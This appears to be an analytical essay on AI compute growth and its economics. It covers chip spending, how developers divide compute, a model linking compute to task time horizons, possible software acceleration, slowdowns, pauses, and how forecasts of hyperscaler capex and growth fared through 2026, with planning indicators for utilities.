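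### From dollars to working chips

Compute grows as companies spend more and chips improve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar usually rises by about 30% a year. Hyperscalers raised their capital spending by about 70% in 2025, so purchases of new compute should have grown about 2.2-fold (1.7 × 1.3). Actual purchases worldwide grew 2.7-fold, and the total stock of AI compute roughly tripled.

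Compute grew faster than spending in 2025, but rising component prices can reverse this. Suppose a server costs $100,000, including $20,000 of memory. If the price of memory doubles, the server costs $120,000, and a company that raises its budget by 50% gets only 25% more servers. A new generation of chips that would have offered 30% more computing per dollar then offers only about 8% more. Most of the rise in memory prices came after the 2025 figures, so they don't reflect the cost of computing in 2026.

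Developers that rent their hardware also paid about 30% more for an hour on a GPU after prices rose in early 2026, so one that tripled its budget would get only 2.3 times as many hours. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, though it had probably agreed to many of its prices before the increase.

New chips also take time to install. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Training a model then takes several months, and testing follows. Money spent on chips in January is therefore unlikely to affect a released model before late summer, and the models released in late 2026 depended on money spent well before the market fell.

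### How developers divide their compute

At the end of 2025, the developers of the most advanced models (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI's share was about 10–15%. Compute outside these laboratories ran uses such as recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and AI for biology or robotics.

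Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on final training runs for the models it released. The other 90% paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's research compute would cost about $9 billion in 2025. Press reports put the company's total cloud bill that year at $16 billion, which leaves about $7 billion, mostly for serving users.

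If final training runs still took a tenth of research compute, they used less than 1% of the world's working AI compute (15% × 9/16 × 1/10 is about 0.8%). Total capital spending is therefore a poor guide to the size of the next model. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's total spending on research compute had grown.

This division also lets the leading developers grow faster than the industry. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic a large amount of compute without the wait for a new data centre.

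But developers cannot keep increasing their share of the world's compute forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two developers start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need worldwide capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thought this feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

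### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress also lets developers get more from each chip. By a common estimate, it cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If training compute grows fourfold in the same year, effective compute grows twelvefold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. Researchers usually cannot observe this progress directly, so they attribute to it whatever improvement the growth in compute does not explain. This calculation has become harder since 2024 because developers have published little about the training compute of their models.

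Some methods also help large models more than small ones. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 8-fold and 98-fold. If much of the progress appears only in larger models, it would slow when compute stops growing.

### A model of compute and time horizon

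METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model starts with two equations:

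Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. F is whatever function turns effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon. The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

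If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing λ/β times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute. The two equations then combine into one:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

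Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past compute from its spending between 2018 and 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They converted dollars into operations by estimating which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. By these rough estimates, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

They tested γ on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly straight lines of similar slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, or 95% after an adjustment for models that had too little or too much data for their size.

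The slope was about 0.45, so with unchanged algorithms, doubling the time horizon would take about 4.6 times as much training compute. An earlier estimate for OpenAI put λ/β at about 0.95. With that value, and with algorithms improving alongside the hardware, a doubling takes about 2.2 times as much research compute.

### How long a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues based their estimate of future compute on an internal OpenAI projection reported by *The Information*. In that projection, compute growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. They compared the result with a forecast in which the old trend continues.

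| Task length and success rate | Delay from slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% | about 2 years |
| One month, 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month, 80% | 7 years |
| One week, 50%, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

The delays are longer for harder tasks because more of the progress towards them has to happen after 2028. The forecast is sensitive to a slight levelling off in the test results for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks more than tripled, as the last row shows.

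Suppose a current model has a time horizon of 16 hours. Its successors would need about 3.4 doublings to reach a work month of 167 hours, which would take about 13.5 months at four months per doubling. If compute growth halved at the start, each doubling would take eight months, and reaching a one-month horizon would take about 27 months.

The dates in the table are based on the slower trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. If it is now doubling every four months, AI would pass more of these milestones before 2028 and the delays would be shorter.

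### Does research need compute for experiments?

The historical data fit the model well, but they are weak evidence of cause. OpenAI's staff and revenue also grew quickly over the same years, and any two quantities that grow steadily appear to move together. The tests on Llama and Qwen are better evidence because they hold the algorithms fixed, but that also means they support only the first equation and cannot show whether experiments drive algorithmic progress.

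Whitfill and colleagues also tested a model in which both human researchers and compute contribute to new algorithms. They gave labour about two-thirds of the weight and assumed that OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. This model still leaves out AI systems that do the researchers' work.

Experiments probably matter, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and the only reliable way to find out is to train the large model. If a project spends half its time waiting for training runs, an AI assistant that finishes everything else instantly can at most double the project's speed. But better researchers might choose more informative experiments, learn more from small ones or waste fewer runs on faulty code.

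Measurements have not settled how easily labour can replace experimental compute, and Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate this was inconclusive. They suggest that developers randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

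### Could software improve without more hardware?

The case for software acceleration starts with a feedback loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps researchers find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would make progress speed up even with a fixed amount of hardware and a fixed number of human researchers:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

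They set the first term to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. A model gains about 6.5 points when its effective compute rises 2.7-fold, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

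Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point.

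The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's 9% would exceed that, but METR's figures would not. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point.

AI developers are using more AI in their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI found signs that AI was helping people who write software for OpenAI's Codex do more per day. But it used language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and it acknowledged that its findings do not prove AI caused the gain.

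An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. AI might get much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as code and mathematics, before it gets better at judging which research questions matter. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company that replaces staff with them still needs hardware.

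In 2026, forecasts shifted towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He uses the term for AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. A later update shortened the project's timelines slightly further. The project's original model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, so the dates depend on hardware as well as software.

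Most forecasters in a 2025 METR study did not expect a large acceleration soon. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8%.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that making models larger brings poor returns. In an early scaling law for language models, the error in predicting text falls with roughly the twentieth root of compute, so halving it takes about a million times as much compute (2^20).

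Time horizon responds much more strongly to training compute. At Whitfill and colleagues' slope of 0.45, a million times as much compute would lengthen it about 500-fold. Small gains in reliability matter on long tasks. A model with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that to 138. Ord's point still applies to cost, because steady doublings of the time horizon require research compute to keep multiplying.

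Funding may limit the growth of AI training systems before physical constraints do. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, estimated that the compute of the largest systems was growing 3.55-fold a year while their cost grew 2.35-fold. A system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only as hardware got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. It would then take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold growth expected between 2022 and 2028.

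A reader thought growth of 1.56-fold a year more likely, because chip factories would keep expanding and suppliers would accept lower profits. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years, still almost three times as long as the first.

A shortage of text could limit what the extra compute achieves. Many recent models activate only a small part of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more text. By the post's estimate, a model of this type trained on the $140 billion system would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate of all the text on the indexed web. Developers could train on the same text more than once or use more of the compute for other kinds of training.

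The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

### Does spending now prevent a compute overhang?

A compute overhang is a stock of available compute that a new method could use at once, causing a sudden jump in capability. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman argued that reaching AGI sooner would leave a smaller overhang and so probably make the later transition more gradual, giving society more time to adapt and to solve safety problems.

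A year later, reports of Altman's multi-trillion-dollar chip plan made this argument harder to defend. *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* objected that the plan worked against his stated reason for moving quickly. When the world has more chips, a developer that finds a much better method can run more copies of the resulting AI or train a larger one.

The two positions conflict only if spending adds chips faster than it brings the new method forward. Suppose that without a boom, compute grows 1.4-fold a year and the method arrives in ten years, when the stock of compute is 29 times today's. With a boom, compute triples every year. If the method then arrives after three years, the stock is 27 times today's and the overhang is slightly smaller than without the boom. If it arrives after four, the stock is 81 times today's and the overhang is almost three times as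 large. The boom would have to bring the method forward by about seven years to avoid increasing the overhang.

Altman's argument is stronger for spending on research than for spending on chips, since research can produce a new method sooner without adding to the stock of chips. The argument also relies on the assumption that chips would pile up if AI developers waited. That was partly true in 2023, because companies were buying chips for games, graphics and recommendation systems anyway. But companies have bought much of the hardware since then for AI, so a slower start would probably have left fewer chips for a new method to use.

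Chips in use for other purposes can still form an overhang, because a developer with a very profitable new method could outbid their current users. More than half of the world's AI compute was probably in such use at the end of 2025. Contracts and the time needed to adapt software would slow the transfer, but Anthropic's Colossus deal shows that a developer can take over a large site quickly.

### What a funding collapse would change

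If funding collapsed, new orders would stop before existing chips were shut down. Most of a data centre's cost is paid before it opens, so owners would have reason to keep running their chips as long as rents covered electricity and upkeep.

The table shows estimates of how the stock of compute would respond. They assume that purchases of new compute had been growing 2.7-fold a year, as in 2025, that each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, and that no chips are retired during the first three years.

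| Spending on new chips | Growth of total compute, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 170% | 170% | 170% |
| Stays level | 82% | 59% | 48% |
| Falls by half, then stays level | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even if spending halved, the world would have 41% more AI compute after a year. If spending stopped, capacity would last longer than if the chips' ages were evenly spread, because on these assumptions about 63% of installed compute is less than a year old. If chips last five years, about 86% of that capacity would still be working after three years, but almost none after five.

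A comment in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggested that a bust might leave models in 2031 with as little as a third of the compute in an optimistic projection. The delay would depend on how fast compute is growing by then. Developers would make up a threefold shortfall in about ten months if compute grew 3.55-fold a year, but would need more than three years if it grew 1.4-fold a year.

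If AI companies' total spending fell, their research spending would probably fall by a larger share. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that a falling market would push these companies to make profits, and that cutting research would be the fastest way to do so. OpenAI's 2025 budget was about $9 billion for research compute and $7 billion for serving users. Cutting the combined amount by a third, while leaving spending on users unchanged, would reduce research compute spending by about 60%.

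Cheaper computing could reverse this. If rental prices also halved, serving the same users would cost $3.5 billion, and the rest of the reduced budget would buy about 60% more research computing than before. A developer tied to long contracts at the old prices would not benefit, but a new company might. Researchers might then be freer to test unusual methods, including some that need less computing.

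A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter argued, to the contrary, that a bust would slow both hardware and algorithmic progress, because rising investment pays for more compute and attracts more people to the field. The effect on algorithms could take time to appear. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed if companies stopped adding compute and staff, because the companies would learn to use what they had more efficiently.

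### What a training pause would change

During a voluntary pause, unlike in a bust, a developer can keep adding hardware. If it stops only final training runs, about a tenth of its research compute goes unused, and researchers can continue their experiments. After the pause, they can train the next model with better methods and more chips. The public waits longer for that model, but it may be a larger improvement.

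Stopping all research for a year causes a longer delay. If research compute normally grows fourfold a year, the slope and λ/β estimates above imply that the time horizon would have doubled about 1.8 times in that year. If chips keep arriving during the pause, the developer can train with four times as much compute when it resumes. Even with the old algorithms, that gives about 0.9 doublings once training finishes. The developer is then about six months behind where it would have been.

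In Whitfill and colleagues' model, most of the remaining delay would also disappear. Experimental compute grows so quickly that algorithmic efficiency depends mainly on recent experiments, so the developer would make up half of any shortfall within months. A pause has a lasting effect in this model only if it also slows hardware purchases, which could happen if a developer without new models loses revenue and orders fewer chips.

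The model probably understates how much a full pause would set back a developer that relies heavily on AI researchers. The pause would also stop their work, and each improvement they failed to make would have helped them find the next one. More hardware could make up for this only if it let them work much faster after the pause.

Limits on data centres affect hardware more directly than a training pause does. *The Economist*, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, counted at least 20 American projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first quarter of 2026, and $85 billion of cancelled projects over three years. That sum is about an eighth of what the four hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026 alone, and developers may have moved some of the projects elsewhere.

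## 2018 to 2026: how the forecasts fared and why indirect effects were missed

Between 2018 and 2024, forecasters wrote mostly about cost, chips and electricity, and almost nothing about local opposition. They missed other things too. In the table below, an error of size means the forecast had the right direction but the wrong amount. An error of timing means events came at a different date or in a different order than forecast, and an error of kind means something else happened.

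| Date and forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Carey | Private firms would reach their limit, about $20 billion for one training run, by about 2022 | Final runs stayed far cheaper, while total spending on AI hardware went far higher | Kind |
| October 2022, BIS | Controls would limit China's ability to make advanced chips | A 7-nanometre processor within a year, but few AI accelerators | Kind, though right on quantity |
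| June 2024, Aschenbrenner | World AI investment of $500 billion in 2026 | About $1 trillion | Size |
| August 2024, Epoch AI | Power would limit training first and chips second, by 2030 | Memory ran short worldwide in late 2025, power only in some regions | Timing, so far |
| January 2025, Wall Street analysts | Hyperscaler capex would grow about 20% in 2025 | It grew about 73% | Size |
| January 2025, investors selling Nvidia | Cheaper models would reduce demand for chips | Demand kept growing | Kind |
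| April 2025, IMF | World growth of 2.8% in 2025 | 3.4% | Size |
| December 2025, Wall Street analysts | Hyperscaler capex of $527 billion in 2026 | About $777 billion | Size |
| April 2026, IMF | World growth of 3.1% in 2026, with the war's disruption fading by mid-year | Still 3.1% in October's forecast, with the Strait of Hormuz closed | Right number, wrong in kind |

Carey was right that no company would pay $20 billion for a training run in those years. But his limit applied only to the cost of a single run, and most of the growth in companies' AI spending came from experiments and serving users.

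The BIS entry is a policy aim with no number attached, so it can be judged only on whether events moved in the intended direction. Epoch AI's score is provisional because its forecast runs to 2030. Aschenbrenner's figure was among the boldest of its time but was still half of Goldman Sachs' estimate for 2026, although the two may not cover exactly the same things.

### Analysts' capex forecasts

The best-documented errors are those of the bank and brokerage analysts who follow the hyperscalers. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the original source, reports that the analysts' consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied capex growth of roughly 20% for the year. Actual growth exceeded 50% both times. The yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* also show growth above 50%, with spending rising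 56% from $154 billion in 2023 to $241 billion in 2024, then 73% to $416 billion in 2025.

| Year | Consensus near the start of the year | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $185 billion | $241 billion | 1.30 |
| 2025 | about $289 billion | $416 billion | 1.44 |
| 2026 | $527 billion | about $777 billion | 1.47 |

The first two forecasts are 20% growth applied to the previous year's total, and the outcome for 2026 is still an estimate.

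Analysts' initial forecasts for 2026 were even lower. In August 2025 they expected Microsoft to increase its capital spending by $7 billion, Google and Amazon by $9 billion and Meta by $25 billion, according to Morningstar (2025). Even if Google and Amazon were each expected to add $9 billion, the total was only $50 billion, whereas the four firms were adding about $320 billion by late 2026. Analysts at the investment firm Roth warned at the time of the forecasts that they might be too low.

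Much of the correction came in one season of company results, when the consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose by $127 billion to $667 billion, according to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*. This suggests that analysts mostly waited for the companies to announce their budgets. The companies' own guidance was also too low. In July 2026, Alphabet raised the top of its range for the year from $190 billion to $205 billion.

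The same thing is happening with forecasts for 2027. A Barron's analysis, carried in Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026), found that by August analysts had raised their first estimates for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183% across five companies. The average revision over the previous decade was 33%, so analysts tended to start low even in ordinary years.

Some of the forecasting error comes from prices. TrendForce expects capex at nine large cloud companies to rise 106% in 2026 while shipments of AI servers rise 32.2%, according to UDN's *集邦科技：九大 CSP 明年資本支出合計突破1.5兆美元 優於預期* (2026). Capex per server would therefore rise about 56%, partly because of buildings and more powerful machines and partly because of more expensive memory. A forecaster who expected about 30% more servers, and assumed spending would grow at the same rate, would have badly underestimated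 spending despite being right about shipments.

Goldman Sachs came closer by using earlier technology booms instead of company budgets. It calculated that hyperscaler capex would have to reach $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s as a share of GDP, and that past booms left room for up to $200 billion above the consensus, or $727 billion in total. That total is 6% below Vanguard's figure, but Goldman Sachs presented it as an upper possibility, and the method would have produced the same number even if the AI boom had ended in January.

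### Two IMF growth forecasts

In April 2025 the IMF expected world growth of 2.8% that year, or 3.2% without the tariffs Trump had just announced, according to InvestorDaily. Actual growth was 3.4%. Even the forecast without the April tariffs was 0.2 points too low, so milder tariffs can explain at most 0.4 points of the 0.6-point error. The IMF credited trade deals, exemptions and companies that rerouted their supply chains. The IMF's *News in 2025 and World GDP* lists AI investment among the other influences, along with government budgets and financial conditions.

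The forecast of April 2026 is harder to score. The IMF published a reference forecast of 3.1%, an adverse case of 2.5% and a severe case of about 2%. The reference forecast assumed that oil would average $82 a barrel, and the adverse case assumed about $100 (Muscat Daily, 2026). Minutes after the release, Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, told reporters that the reference forecast might already be out of date and that the adverse case looked increasingly likely (TELS Global, *The IMF's "adverse scenario" looks increasingly likely*, 2026).

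He was right about oil. By October the IMF expected oil to average almost $96, close to the adverse case, but it still expected growth of 3.1%, as in the mild case. AI investment and adjustments in the oil market had offset the effect of higher oil prices on growth. The growth figure alone therefore makes the IMF's forecast for 2026 look better than it was.

### Why indirect effects were missed

Relieving one shortage exposes the next. Suppose packaging plants can finish 100 accelerators, memory makers can supply enough for 110 and the grid can power 125. Doubling packaging capacity then raises output by only 10%, because memory runs out. Packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023, and by 2025 the worst shortage was in memory. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the chief executive of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling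 equipment, was naming electricity, permits and skilled labour as limits. Forecasting such a sequence requires knowing the spare capacity at every stage, which suppliers rarely publish.

People also change their plans in response to the spending or to forecasts about it. UDN reported that TrendForce raised its 2027 capex forecast partly because some parts suppliers had begun asking cloud companies to pay in advance to secure deliveries. Companies that expect a shortage spend earlier, and the higher spending then seems to confirm the expectation. Reactions can also make a forecast fail, as when Washington approved large chip sales to China and Beijing kept most of the delivered chips off the mainland.

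The investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 assumed that cheaper AI would mean less spending on chips. That depends on how strongly customers respond to price, which economists call elasticity and which nobody had measured for AI. If the price of a task falls to a tenth and the elasticity is 0.7, customers buy about five times as many tasks and spend half as much in total. If the elasticity is 1.3, they buy about 20 times as many and spend twice as much.

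New uses then raised demand further. A program that works through a long task on its own can use 10 to 40 times as many tokens as a simple exchange with a chatbot, according to *Why $650 billion in AI investment is not a bubble* (Azhar, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's prices for Nvidia chips from two older generations rose 30–50% from the previous quarter. The rise shows that demand was strong, but not that lower costs caused that demand, because better models would have attracted customers even at the old prices.

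Separate shocks can also arrive together, as the war with Iran and the AI boom did in 2026. Any particular pair is unlikely, but if five independent risks each have a 20% chance of occurring in a year, two or more will occur in about one year in four. Forecasters usually examine risks one at a time, though their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In March 2026 the insurer Allianz judged that AI spending could withstand the war, at least for a while. Allianz's *AI capex cycle* (2026) got the direction of spending right, but its estimate of about $575 billion for the year's hyperscaler capex was more than a quarter too low. It also pointed out that the war threatened supplies of natural gas and helium to chip factories in South Korea and Taiwan, a link that separate forecasts of oil prices and AI spending would not have included.

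Shared lenders, suppliers and customers make large losses more likely without changing the average loss. Suppose a lender makes ten equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default. If the borrowers are unconnected, the chance that three or more default is about 1%. If all ten depend on one AI developer that has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all ten default is 5%. The expected loss is half a loan in both cases, so a lender who looks only at the average will miss the greater risk of a large loss.

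Share prices showed a mild form of this in October 2026. Barclays downgraded three hardware companies, Dell, HPE and NetApp, whose shares fell 11%, 8% and 7%. Oracle, which Barclays had not downgraded, fell 9%, and CoreWeave fell 15%, according to ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026). But Gartner had published its warning about AI revenue at about the same time, so some of the fall may have been a response to bad news that affected all five companies.

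### What forecasters did foresee

Whether these causes make indirect effects unpredictable depends on what one is trying to forecast. Forecasts of mechanisms, dates and magnitudes have had very different records.

Forecasters identified several mechanisms early. In 2024, Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI both described the strain on electricity grids. A working paper by the economist Storm for the Institute for New Economic Thinking warned about circular financing between the large AI companies. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* said that share prices were well above what fundamentals justified, and that links between banks and other lenders could spread the damage from a sharp fall.

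None of the forecasts gave a date for the fall in share prices. American shares kept rising for most of another year after the IMF's warning, and even after its steep fall, the S&P 500 closed on 20 November 2026 slightly above its level at the start of the year. An investor who heeded the warning and sold at the end of 2025 would have gained nothing by selling, even though the risk was real.

Forecasters could predict the size of changes only a short time ahead. TrendForce's February 2026 forecast of that quarter's DRAM prices was only slightly too low, but price talks were already under way. None of the 2024 forecasts described above included a more than fourfold rise in memory prices, although manufacturers were already switching production to high-bandwidth memory.

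The forecasters' success in identifying mechanisms also looks better in hindsight than it was, because so many people wrote about the boom that some were bound to mention whatever happened next. Other equally plausible mechanisms have not appeared. In 2023 Cahn expected a surplus of GPUs, but three years later CoreWeave's chief executive said his company was "largely sold out through 2027". Some warnings can hardly be tested, such as Storm's prediction that projections of exponential growth would turn out to be wrong, because such projections are certain to fail at some date.

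### Planning without a date

A planner can begin by widening the forecast into a range. Vanguard shows a consensus of about $1.1 trillion in spending for 2027 and almost the same for each year to 2030. If the consensus is too low by as much as it was in 2024, 2025 and 2026, spending in 2027 will be $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion. But all three errors come from one boom, so they don't help in estimating a slump. To allow for a slump, a planner could halve the consensus to $550 billion, since one investor quoted by Thoelcke thought that spending to 2030 might fall short of earlier projections by about half. The top of the range is then almost three times the bottom, which is uncomfortably wide but reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

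With such a range, it makes sense to choose an option that is tolerable in every case. Suppose a developer asks a utility for 1 gigawatt of power. New supply costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt, and in a slump the developer would use only 0.3 gigawatts. The utility can build the full gigawatt at once, or build half and pay $0.1 billion to hold a site for the rest.

- In a slump, building everything wastes $1.75 billion. Building half wastes $0.5 billion plus the $0.1 billion for the site, so it saves $1.15 billion.
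- In a boom, building half costs $0.1 billion for the site and perhaps $0.3 billion in profit lost through delay.

Building half is the better choice if the chance of a slump is above about 26%. The utility can judge whether the risk is that high without predicting the date of a slump or the size of the AI industry.

Leading indicators help planners revise their judgements. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar uses five gauges: AI investment as a share of GDP, investment relative to AI revenue, revenue growth, share valuations and the quality of funding. Under his rule, reported in Fortune (2025), the industry is in a boom if no more than one gauge is red, two call for caution, and three or more mean a bubble. In early 2026 Azhar rated none red. Yet investment was 4.7 times AI revenue, and by his own figures the equivalent ratio in the telecommunications bubble had peaked at just over 4. He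 was reassured because the AI ratio had fallen from 6.1 in five months. That may have been reasonable, but it shows why a planner should set warning thresholds, and decide whether they apply to a gauge's level or its direction, before looking at the readings.

The utility could use the set of readings below, three of which have already appeared. Early in the year, Finviz projected that capex would take about 92% of hyperscalers' operating cash flow, and by September a London research firm expected it to take nearly all of it (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). Thoelcke reports that Oracle had 97.9% of its GPUs in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher.

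| Indicator | Caution | Alarm | Latest reading | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment as a share of US GDP | 2% | 5% | 1.8% in 2026 | Calm |
| Hyperscaler capex as a share of operating cash flow | 80% | 100% | Nearly 100% in 2026 | Caution |
| AI investment divided by AI revenue | 4 | 6 | 4.7 in early 2026 | Caution |
| Rents for older accelerators | Fall for one quarter | Fall for two quarters | Up 30–50% in a quarter | Calm |
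| Yield on a large neocloud's bonds | 10% | 15% | 16% in October 2026 | Alarm |

The GDP levels come from Goldman Sachs, which found that investment in comparably important earlier technologies peaked at 2–5% of GDP. It expects AI investment to reach 2.5% in 2027, which would turn the first signal to caution. Capex at 100% of operating cash flow leaves no free cash flow. The other levels are partly based on judgement.

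A signal can also depend on how investment is defined. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) put American investment in computers, telecommunications equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. That is already above the caution level, but the measure includes a good deal of spending unrelated to AI and averaged 1.3% from 2009 to 2024.

Some plausible indicators warn too early to be useful alone. *Bubble or Buildout?*, a guide by the consultancy Creative Strategies, treats it as a warning sign when capex stays in the high 20s as a percentage of revenue without revenue catching up. Meta had reached 44% and Microsoft 39% in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and both then spent far more. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) also found that capex relative to depreciation had passed its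 dot-com peak, although the funding was not yet as fragile as it was then.

Under Azhar's rule, the one red signal in the table would still indicate a boom, but the combination of signals is more informative than the count. Weak borrowers are paying high interest rates while customers are still using nearly all the available computing capacity, so the problem in late 2026 is more with finance than with demand. The utility could therefore build the first half, ask neoclouds for a large deposit and accept hyperscalers on ordinary terms. High rents don't necessarily indicate strong demand, since expensive memory can hold them up by raising the price of new servers. But if rents fell for two quarters in a row while credit remained expensive, demand would probably be weakening, and the utility should not build the second half.
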